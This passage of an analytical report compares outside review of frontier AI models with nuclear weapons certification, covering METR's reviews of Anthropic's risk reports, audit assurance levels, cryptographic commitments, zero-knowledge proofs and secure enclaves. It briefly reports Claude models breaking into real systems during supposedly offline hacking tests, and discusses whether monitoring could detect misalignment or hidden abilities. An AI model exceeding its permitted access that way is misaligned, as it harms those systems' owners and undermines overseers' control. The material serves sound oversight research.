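METR is the nearest counterpart to JASON for frontier models, though it reviews company secrets rather than state secrets. Its access has varied widely. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development was very low. It did not think the company's report "adequately supports its conclusion".

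The most instructive review, from October 2026, examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They would have had little chance of noticing if the report had left out an important incident.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. The argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with every improvement in the models, so people who heard only that METR agreed shouldn't assume its agreement extends to the next model.

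METR's reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This criticism is serious because a report that would look much the same for a dangerous model as for a safe one is weak evidence of safety.

The examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring were withheld from the public. Readers of the public report had therefore been too confident in the monitoring, and only someone with access to the withheld evidence could tell them so. METR showed them which part of the argument to trust less, though they still do not know what the examples were or how much weaker the monitoring is.

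METR had much better access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

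Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but it removed most of the key evidence from the November one. Reviewers who see more usually have more they cannot publish, so heavy redaction can be a sign of good access. It also makes outsiders depend more on the reviewers' judgment. METR reduced this problem by securing in advance the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published its estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising.

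Collecting evidence for an outside reviewer can lead a company to find problems itself. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be offline. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed the missing set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

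### Four levels of assurance

"METR reviewed it" can thus mean that METR's staff read one document or that they spent eleven weeks inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make such differences plain:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
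- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an examination of the company as a whole. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- At AAL-3, auditors take still fewer of the company's assurances for granted. Nobody can do this yet, for both technical and organizational reasons.
- At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. This is also out of reach for now.

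On this scale, METR's October review was probably AAL-1 at most, since it relied on a single company document. The November assessment looks closer to AAL-2, though it addressed only one question. A reader who knew these levels would know that neither review could rule out deception.

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should interview staff and see the inside of the model, its training process, and the company's decision records and use of computing power. A company could protect the most sensitive items by showing them to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises. An AI system could also summarize material that the auditors cannot read directly, but they would then have to trust the system's summary.

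They also want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when any assumption stops being true, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A government-approved nonprofit would audit the auditors.

Employees of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that might carry out such audits helped write the paper, so they have an interest in demand for the audits. But the companies' own policies suggest that outside pressure is necessary. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 developers and found mechanisms for independent oversight "largely absent". Seven of the 12 scored zero even for internal audit.

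A company can open only its own files to an auditor, which limits what these levels can offer for classified evaluations. Anthropic has only NNSA's high-level metrics and guidance on nuclear weapons, so that is all an auditor with complete access to the company would find. Even an AAL-4 audit could confirm only that Anthropic had reported NNSA's verdict honestly, not that the verdict was right. To check the verdict, someone outside NNSA would need clearance to see the test.

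### One director who sets the threshold and judges the models

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes cleared reviewers of this kind for hacking ability. Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 has the NSA director both set the classified threshold and decide which models have crossed it. Nobody outside can catch a mistake in either.

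Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 and a model scores 61. The director could count the model as covered, or could raise the threshold to 65, which would exclude the model. There may be good technical reasons for the increase, but outsiders would not know about it, and no other official would have to approve it.

Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centers, which are independently run institutions that work mainly for the government. Her examples include MITRE's national security center, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the department. Those contracts restrict outside work, so the centers do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies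 would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services based on an independent assessor's report.

The proposal would probably catch errors. It would be less effective against pressure from above, because the Defense Department would choose and pay the people who check the work of the NSA, its own agency. It also gives the government the final decision, so the public would need to know when officials had overruled an assessor.

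The weapons program separates the two jobs more clearly, since the military sets the requirements and the laboratory directors judge whether the weapons meet them. Even so, the standard can shift to fit the result. JASON disclosed in 2009 that the military had modified its requirements for some warheads "to maintain certification", and attributed the changes to a better understanding of how the weapons had always performed. Hunter thought the military was relaxing the requirements to fit the weapons, and doubted that this could continue. Outsiders could not tell who was right, but they knew that the requirements had changed.

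### What outside review costs

Outside review is slow. NNSA sent JASON's November 2019 letter to the Senate 135 days after its date, and publishing the 2026 summary also took 135 days. These delays don't matter much for plutonium, which ages slowly. But the executive order allows the government at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. METR published its October review about three months after the date to which Anthropic's claim applied, and by then Anthropic had newer models. Reviewers could save time by obtaining clearances and examining the test before a model arrives. They would then only have to check how the agency had applied the test to that model.

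Each additional reviewer also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May others tried and failed to reach its internal data through a part of its system it had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. Classified material would need much stronger protection than a small nonprofit normally has, which is a practical argument for Liu's research centers.

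A more basic objection is that the agency under review often controls who may review it. The Energy Department, which includes NNSA, grants clearances for nuclear weapons data. In 1993 its secretary arranged one for Frank von Hippel in a day because she wanted to hear from critics. An official who wanted to avoid criticism could delay a critic's application. It would be safer if a congressional committee chose some of the reviewers and the law set a deadline for clearing them.

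Reviewers who want to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism. In its report on four AI companies, METR acknowledged that its relationships with them had influenced some of its judgment calls. Yet METR rejected the argument in Anthropic's February report and still received far deeper access that autumn, and JASON went on working for NNSA after undercutting its case for a pit factory. These cases are somewhat reassuring, but an outsider is unlikely to hear of a reviewer who quietly lost access.

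### What a useful unclassified summary must state

Most of what readers lacked in these cases was not secret. A summary of a secret review, whether of a warhead or a model, should state:

- **The question.** It should name who asked it and anyone who later narrowed it, as NNSA, JASON and Senate staff did in 2019.
- **What the verdict covers.** For a model, this means the exact version, the safeguards in force and the dangers tested. It should also list what the reviewers did not examine, which would have prevented Hunter's complaint.
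- **What the reviewers saw.** Readers need to know how long the reviewers had, whether they ran tests or only read about them, and what they asked for and did not get.
- **The verdict and its strength.** A range is better than a phrase like "for decades". If the reviewers found no evidence of a problem, they should add how likely they would have been to find one.
- **The main reason for the verdict.** "Low risk because the model is not capable enough" and "low risk because the safeguards work" call for different precautions.
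- **The effect of the withheld evidence.** For each main claim, the reviewers should state whether it made them more confident than the public text would, less confident, or neither.
- **Changes to the threshold.** The date and direction are enough if the number is secret.
- **Disagreements.** Reviewers who dissent, and the agency or company under review, should each get a few sentences in the same document, so that readers do not have to wait months for letters to a congressman.
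- **When the verdict expires.** It should give a date and the events that would end it sooner, such as a more capable version or a new tool.
- **Who had power over the text.** This includes who chose, paid and cleared the reviewers, who could veto or cut the summary, whether they did, and the dates on which the reviewers finished it and the public received it.

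## Cryptographic and hardware proof that a hidden test was run

Readers of even the best summary of a secret review have to trust the people who wrote it. But some of the summary's claims are about computer files, such as which version of a model the testers used and whether they changed the questions afterward, and cryptography can prove these claims without revealing the files. Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem with physical objects.

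### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside it

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle 500 warheads. Inspectors need to know that the objects entering the dismantling plant are real warheads, not empty shells. Detailed radiation measurements would show this but would also reveal the warheads' design. Past treaties mostly avoided this problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the United States and Russia limited the weapons they had ready to use, and checked each other's declarations by satellite and through inspections that mostly involved simple measurements.

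One solution is an information barrier. A detector takes the full measurement, but a sealed computer compares it with what a real warhead should show and lights only a green or a red lamp. Both sides then have to trust the computer, but the host country worries that the inspectors have hidden a recorder in it, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a matching test that never records the secret in readable form. *ZKPs* (2020) explains the idea with photographic film. The inspectors start with one warhead they accept as genuine and one object they doubt. The host prepares two films, each carrying the negative of the image a genuine warhead would make, and seals them in boxes. The inspectors choose which box goes behind which object, and radiation then passes through both objects onto the films. A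 genuine warhead adds its positive image to the negative and leaves the film a uniform gray, while a fake leaves a visible pattern.

A cheating host could prepare one negative to match the fake, but would have to guess which box the inspectors will put behind that negative. The fake therefore has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten. An honest host reveals nothing, because a gray film contains no image. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated this kind of comparison on harmless test objects, using detectors that have no electronics to tamper with.

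But a match shows only that two objects are alike. If the reference is a dummy, a second dummy will pass. The inspectors need a reference they have good reason to trust, such as a warhead from an active-duty missile they picked at random.

### Fingerprints published before the test

Suppose a government agency has 200 secret multiple-choice questions about hard steps in building a weapon, and will treat a model as dangerous if it answers at least 120 correctly. A developer submits a new model, and the agency later announces that it scored below the threshold. Outsiders would like to know that the agency did not drop ten questions the model got right or raise the threshold after seeing the answers.

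The agency can rule this out with a commitment, a short public record that locks in the contents of a secret file without revealing them. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a fingerprint, typically 64 characters long. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. Before the test, the agency publishes two fingerprints in a dated public log, one for the questions and answer key and one for the grading program and threshold. The developer adds a third for the model's weights.

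Fingerprints of short files need extra protection. The threshold must be a number from 0 to 200, so if the agency hashed it alone, anyone could hash all 201 possibilities and see which one matched. The agency therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and keeps that number secret too.

After the test, a cleared reviewer can hash the agency's files again and compare the hashes with those in the log. If the NSA director raised a secret threshold from 60 to 65, as in the previous section's example, the hashes would no longer match. Outsiders would learn that something had changed, but not what the change was.

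*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies commitments to tracking warheads under a treaty. Its prototype combines hash functions, including the Russian standard GOST, so that neither country has to rely on the other's.

Publishing commitments costs almost nothing, and agencies could start now. But an agency could abuse them by registering 20 versions of a test and later mentioning only the one that gave the result it wanted. The log should therefore number every entry, and the agency should have to report an outcome for each. Commitments also do not show that anybody ran the test.

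### Proving the score

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The agency would want to prove, roughly, that there are weights, questions and a grading program that match the three published fingerprints and give a score below the threshold when run together.

Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. Running a language model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and columns, takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed answer *C*, the checker picks a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about three million steps. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so the chance that 20 random lists all miss the error is less than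 one in a million. The person making the claim must commit to *C* before seeing the lists, or they could choose an error that the lists would miss. Modern proofs use more elaborate checks of this kind and can also hide the matrices.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built an early version for model tests. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that requires no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier.) Their software translates a model into a long list of arithmetic rules. For each test question, it then proves that weights with the published fingerprint produce the stated answer. The developer can publish these proofs in a bundle, which reveals the answers, or make one further proof that reveals only the score.

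Their system worked only for tiny models. Others handle much larger ones:

| Measured by | Model | Parameters | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one inference |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), testing an older system, zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes for one inference |
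| Solberg (2026), in *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Anthropic's FlashProve, as Solberg describes it | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second |

A token is a word or piece of a word, and parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. The tests used different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so the times are not strictly comparable. But the largest model in the table has about 1.6 million times as many parameters as the smallest.

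Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November, mainly so that users could check that a reply came from the model they had asked for. The company also released the software as open source (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's most likely next one after up to 1,024 tokens of text. This is a serious limitation for long replies, but a multiple-choice answer needs only one token. At 111 tokens per second, proving the answers to the agency's 200 questions would take about half an hour on one graphics processor (GPU), even if every question were 1,024 tokens long.

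However, models often do worse when they must answer without reasoning first, so the test that is cheapest to prove is likely to understate what a model can do. Solberg's system, Sable, covers whole replies of several thousand tokens. With 4,096 tokens for each question and reply, 200 proofs would take about five hours on one GPU and cost about $13, at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents each. These figures are for a 32-billion-parameter model, but even a hundred times the cost would be small next to the salaries of the experts who wrote the questions.

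Proving that a hacking test was run is much harder, because the model may work for hours on a simulated network with many tools, and the proof would have to cover the network and tools as well as the model. Sable's longest demonstration covered 16,384 tokens. Proofs also cannot cover a human expert's judgment of an essay, though they could cover a grading program.

### What the proofs leave out

Both FlashProve and Sable prove the behavior of a modified copy of the model. Ordinary models compute with rounded decimals, and differences in rounding can change an answer from one machine to another. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so the developers convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A test depends on the overall score, however, and on two related models the converted versions scored within 1.7 points of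 the originals on a general knowledge exam and a set of math problems. A tester could account for this difference by adding two points of uncertainty to the margin, unless the score was already close to the threshold.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects more strongly to the conversion because companies do not serve the whole-number model. Song also puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a fast commercial system needs to read the same text. Song's alternative checks random samples of the original computation. But at the default settings, it accepts a response even if the provider skipped just under half of the computation or replaced just under half of the tokens.

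That tolerance makes sense for Song's purpose, which is to catch companies that secretly save money by serving a cheaper model, but much less for a safety test, where changing one token can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much work. A dishonest developer could still change 10% of the tokens, so spot checks are a poor substitute for complete proofs in safety testing.

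Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for the agency. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs of this kind would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights. A zero-knowledge proof can keep both the weights and the questions from the public, but whoever makes the proof needs both. Either the developer sees the agency's questions, or the agency must have the weights.

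### A sealed computer that neither side can open

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing needs to protect both sides' secrets. A secure enclave does this in hardware. It is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how one works. The invented evaluation would run like this:

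1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate, so that anyone can recognize the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes all the software inside it and signs the fingerprints.
3. The agency and the developer each compare those fingerprints with software they have already inspected. If anything differs, they send nothing.
4. The agency sends its questions in encrypted form, and the developer sends the weights. The chip keeps everything in memory encrypted.
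5. The software checks that both files match the public log, runs the test, and signs a statement such as "below threshold". The enclave then erases its contents and shuts down.

The parties may also have secret software, such as the developer's code for running the model, and hidden code could leak the questions. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side black out parts of its code while a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere.

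An enclave can be in either party's building or a third party's. For classified questions, the obvious place is a government laboratory, so that the questions never leave it. The developer would then depend on the chip to protect its weights. The host's only special power is to switch the enclave off, so it could stop a test but not read it or fake the result. If the parties arrange for only one of them to receive the result, that party could withhold it. The public log helps with both problems, because outsiders would see that somebody had registered a test and never reported an outcome.

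Enclaves need much less computing than proofs, but their users must trust the manufacturer, including not to conspire with the computer's owner. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware, so a signature deserves less trust if the chip has known weaknesses that haven't been fixed. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) points out that running the test on chips from two manufacturers, as a precaution, makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, since either enclave could expose the secrets. For nuclear questions, a leak is worse than a false result because officials can correct only the false result.

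### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that they used public stand-ins for a secret model and test. The model was GPT-2, which was small and already old, and the test was five rows of biology questions. The exercise took 28 minutes, and people spent all but 71 seconds of that preparing and approving the computation.

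Schnabl and colleagues ran three standard benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon enclave that had no GPU. The model produced fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of 12 cents. Running without a GPU raised the cost about 22-fold, to $2.61, and the enclave more than doubled that. The compressed model answered 51.4% of a set of knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. If compression lowers scores in this way on a test for dangerous capabilities, the model will look safer than it is.

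Enclaves with GPUs have since removed most of this slowdown. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, June 2026) reports on tests by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, which ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. The protection slowed ordinary use by 6.7%. When the testers also recorded the model's internal activity, the slowdown rose to about 33%, mostly because the recording tool made the processors exchange many more messages. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company that supplied the enclaves. Even the larger slowdown is modest, and access to a model's internals could help testers who suspect that it is hiding an ability.

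Two months later, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explained in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the Gemini model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the two evaluators were AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, which used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own prompts.

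The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was small and fairly old by then. No model had ever processed AVERI's prompts, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, among other subjects. Trask and colleagues reported that the enclave added less than 5% computing overhead. They found that the main burden was again the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

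The pilot fell short of its design in several ways. The engineers could not rewrite all of Google's proprietary code to use only approved functions, so nobody outside Google could check all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy. Google owned the model, rented out the computer and ran the service that signed and verified the enclave's report, so an evaluator who distrusted Google would have had reason to object. Using another company's cloud would partly solve this problem.

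AVERI's staff also graded the model's replies outside the automated process, so the enclave's proof covers the replies but not the grades. Because Trask and colleagues report no scores, their paper is evidence that the method works, but readers can't use it to judge whether the model was safe.

Singapore's institute and NIST, the US standards agency, are both showing interest. NIST plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers' and data owners' secrets. But no public demonstration has used classified questions. Even with an overhead of 5%, officials would first have to decide that the law allows such questions to be put in an enclave.

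### A valid signature on a weak test

Suppose that in the invented evaluation the fingerprints match, the enclave signs "below threshold", and a zero-knowledge proof confirms the result for people who distrust the chip. The proof is made inside the enclave, the only place that holds both secrets. Outsiders now know that the test ran as stated, but South and colleagues write that such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The result would look the same even if the 200 questions were about steps that nobody finds difficult.

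These tools can prove how much effort went into a test, but not that it was enough. For example, the agency could commit to giving the model 50 attempts per question and a set of search tools, and the enclave could confirm that the model got both. But skilled testers read a reply, change their approach and try again, as NNSA's staff presumably did during their year of attacking Claude. In an enclave where both sides must approve all code before it runs, any change of approach that needs new code also needs new approval. The agency could approve a general tool for open-ended conversation with the model, but the developer would then find it harder to rule out that the testers were extracting the model's secrets. Enclaves are therefore best suited to fixed sets of questions, which reveal less of what a model can do than adaptive testing does.

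### Whether the public gets the tested model

A signed result also does not show that the developer released the model the agency tested. Schnabl and colleagues address this by also running the released model in an enclave, which checks its fingerprint and attaches the test result to every reply. South and colleagues suggest a less demanding method, in which users challenge the developer to prove where particular replies came from. If 300 random challenges all succeed, users can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of replies came from another model, provided the developer cannot predict which replies they will challenge.

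However, any update to the weights changes the fingerprint, whether it fixes a spelling habit or adds a dangerous skill. A developer that updates its model monthly would therefore need a new test each month or another way to show that the old result still applies. A fingerprint of the weights alone also does not cover the instructions, tools and filters around the model, which a safety claim may depend on.

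Testers often check for dangerous capabilities using a version of the model without refusal training. Its weights differ from those of the released model, so the two fingerprints will not match even if the developer is honest. Schnabl and colleagues' method might solve this. Their enclave can take in one version of a model, modify it, and sign a statement linking the two versions' fingerprints. They used this only to compress a model, but suggest that it could also cover further training. A developer could then prove that it made the released model by adding refusal training to the tested one. Outsiders would still need evidence that the added training had not taught the model anything dangerous.

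This scheme cannot detect a model that the developer never registers. Baker's history of arms control describes a similar gap in early nuclear verification, which concentrated on the facilities countries had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections, governments strengthened the system, and inspectors now also follow up tips from intelligence agencies about undeclared sites. Baker found no known major failures under the stronger system. A developer could likewise have perfect proofs for every model it sells while its staff use a more capable one that no outsider has heard of. To find that model, outsiders would need inspections or employees willing to report it.

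## Cases where secret assessments proved wrong

A cryptographic proof can confirm that a secret test ran as stated, but not that the experts responsible for it understood the danger. The best evidence about their judgment is how earlier assessments turned out. Several confident assessments of US nuclear weapons were wrong, and enough is now public to show what the experts believed and how they discovered the errors.

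### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a Los Alamos-designed device on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Brookings gives the prediction as 5 to 6 megatons. By either account, the explosion was two to three times as powerful as expected. The scientists had not realized how much the fuel would contribute.

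Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test reached inhabited islands within hours. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the fallout exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation, and calls Bravo the only US nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians. The yield was only one factor, and the history also examines the winds and the fallout forecasts.

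The Bravo explosion exposed the error in the prediction. More computing would not have helped if the calculation started from the same wrong assumption, though laboratory measurements of the fuel might have. Los Alamos's short account of Bravo mentions nobody who had doubted the prediction. Five weeks later, a device from the rival laboratory, Livermore, produced only about a tenth of its expected yield in the same test series.

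The predicted range was only one megaton wide, and the result was eight megatons above it. The range presumably accounted for the uncertainties the scientists knew about, but not the one that caused the error.

### The Polaris warhead

The W47 was the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile. Livermore wanted a design in which an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion, but the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 prevented the necessary tests, so the designers added a mechanical safety device instead. Such devices had worked in other weapons, and the designers had "every confidence" in the warhead, according to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987).

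Corrosion later stopped the device from working properly. Many of the warheads staff sampled would not arm fully, so a large fraction of those in service were duds, and the number was rising as the warheads aged. Livermore switched to a safer design that did not need the device, and confirmed with a nuclear test that the new design worked.

Sampling caught this fault. A nuclear test of a new W47 would probably have missed it, because the corrosion took time to develop. When a fault is this common, a small sample is enough to find it. If half the warheads are duds, four drawn at random have a 94% chance of including at least one. Miller and colleagues do not mention anyone who had predicted the problem.

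### What testers found after the moratorium

The United States fielded seven new nuclear weapon designs during the testing moratorium. By the time testing resumed in late 1961, the stockpile held 24 designs, four of which had problems that only further tests could resolve. Five of the 10 designs fielded over the next few years developed such problems.

The W52, a warhead for an Army missile, is the clearest example of a misleading calculation. After two accidents with explosives killed six people at Los Alamos in 1959, the laboratory switched the W52 to a safer explosive. A moratorium on nuclear testing prevented it from testing the new version, so it relied on computer calculations and non-nuclear experiments. The scientists trusted the result so much that they did not test the warhead promptly when the moratorium ended, and it entered service in April 1962. When they finally tested it,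 the yield was a fraction of what they expected, too low for the military to accept. Within three months, they redesigned the warhead and tested it successfully.

Computers and experiments have improved enormously since then, but they had already improved a good deal about two decades later, when Los Alamos had the W80 cruise missile warhead ready for deployment. Non-nuclear tests at low temperature showed no sign of trouble, but a nuclear test at low temperature then produced a small fraction of the expected yield.

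Another fault affected both laboratories. When Livermore tested its W45 warhead in an aged condition, the yield was half what it had expected. Miller and colleagues report that six Los Alamos designs were unexpectedly sensitive to the same kind of ageing. Each laboratory could have reviewed the other's warheads and passed them, because neither expected ageing to have so large an effect.

The B28 bomb is the closest parallel to a safety claim about an AI model. The claim was that an accident setting off the bomb's ordinary explosive at one point would not cause a significant nuclear explosion. More than a third of the tests of this class of device had examined that danger. During the testing moratorium, scientists analyzed the latest data and realized that those tests had not covered the worst case. The military effectively grounded the bomb and put some bomber missions in Europe on hold,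 at a time of high international tension. Data from an earlier test allowed Los Alamos to switch production to a safer design.

In this case, the laboratories could find the mistake by reviewing what the earlier explosions had tested, without setting off a new one. AI testers make a similar mistake if they ask a model for dangerous help only in ways that it is likely to refuse.

Fifteen of the 41 nuclear weapon designs fielded after 1958 needed further nuclear tests to identify or resolve a problem. Nuclear testing revealed the problem in about three-quarters of those cases.

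### The same secret record, read two ways

Miller and colleagues wrote their report to argue that testing should continue. Six members of Congress had asked Livermore's director to let Ray Kidder, a veteran weapons designer there, study whether past faults showed a need for testing. The director gave Kidder access to the material and had Miller write a separate report.

Kidder's report, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), reached the opposite conclusion. It reviewed 14 designs that opponents of a test ban often cited and found that the designs' problems had "little if any relevance" to the weapons then in service. Kidder had already made part of this argument in a dispute with Jack Rosengren, whose unclassified 1983 study was a favorite source for those opponents. Kidder examined Rosengren's cases in *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report* and, after Rosengren defended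 them, replied in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*. There he argued that the W45, W47 and W52 had not been adequately tested before they entered service, so confidence in thoroughly tested weapons could survive a ban.

Miller and colleagues replied that no weapon is ever "thoroughly tested". A typical design underwent fewer than 10 nuclear tests in its lifetime, and in every disputed case the experts had thought at the time that they had tested enough. For an outsider, this is the stronger point, because Kidder's explanation of why those weapons failed, though good, became available only after the failures and so does not help anyone judge the next assessment.

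A University of California committee also spent many days at the laboratories, read classified material and agreed with Miller's side that thorough testing was impossible. Miller and colleagues called its study much deeper than any other independent review. But the university managed both laboratories, so the committee was less independent than they implied.

The 1987 report also warned that without nuclear tests, the judgment of weapons scientists might decay in as little as three to five years. The last test was in 1992, and the directors have continued to certify the weapons for three decades. The warning may have been too pessimistic, or later investment in computers and experiments may have prevented the decay. Some of the certifications may also be too confident, and no public evidence rules that out.

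The dispute over the W76 submarine warhead in the 2000s is unresolved for the same reason. In April 2005, William Broad reported in the New York Times that some weapons scientists, including Richard Morse, a former Los Alamos physicist, thought the warhead had a basic design flaw that could make it explode with far less force than intended. The government denied the flaw existed. Two teams had reassessed the warhead in the 1990s, and no finding of this kind had become public. NNSA later refurbished the W76, finishing in 2018.

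Sampling warheads would not settle whether the W76 design is flawed, because a design flaw would be present in every warhead, including those in perfect condition. Simulation might satisfy the laboratories, but critics who distrust the codes have little reason to accept the results. The W76 therefore cannot be counted as either a proven error or a false alarm.

### Who is most certain

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough" in how much people trusted official claims about the accuracy of nuclear missiles. People who produced the measurements were fairly uncertain about them. People who used the results and were committed to the program, such as its managers, were much more certain. Uncertainty rose again among people who were alienated from the program or favored a rival technology.

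People who work on an assessment can be less certain of it than the people they report to, because they know how much judgment goes into each number, while their superiors may see only the number. For example, the United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California toward Kwajalein, in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic toward the Soviet Union. Any claim about their accuracy on that route relied on inference, and critics argued that unmeasured errors might affect it. MacKenzie's "certainty trough", which describes this pattern, is a rough sketch based on interviews, so it does not show how large the differences in certainty were.

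The weapon failures do not fit the pattern well. The designers of the W47 and the W52 were as close to the work as anyone could be, and they were confident. Being close to the work seems to help with doubts about how well a measurement was made, but it may not help people question an assumption that all their colleagues share.

Gusterson, in his essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, reports that nuclear weapons designers at Livermore had great confidence in the stockpile, partly because experiments and computer codes gave consistent results and partly because the designers agreed with one another. Their agreement is weak evidence if they all learned from the same people. In 1995 a senior designer warned him that codes can make beginners overconfident, and compared such beginners to drunk drivers who trust their own judgment.

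Kidder had wanted testing to end, but he and the physicist Richard Garwin later criticized the program that replaced it. Kidder had envisaged replacing old weapons with identical copies, whereas the laboratories were allowing changes to the weapons they refurbished. But copying has failed too. Miller and colleagues describe how Livermore rebuilt the W68, another submarine warhead, with a more stable explosive and some substitute materials. The rebuilt version had a lower yield than expected, and the designers could not explain why.

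In *No Serious Problems*, the activist Greg Mello (1995) argued that official confidence in nuclear weapons may have little to do with the weapons themselves. He wrote that the arsenal was becoming more reliable as older types were retired, while confidence in it was falling because nuclear weapons were losing political importance. Mello opposed the laboratories' plans, so he had a motive to argue this. His distinction between confidence and reliability is still useful, because a change in officials' confidence does not show that the weapons have changed.

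### Tests that were supposed to be offline

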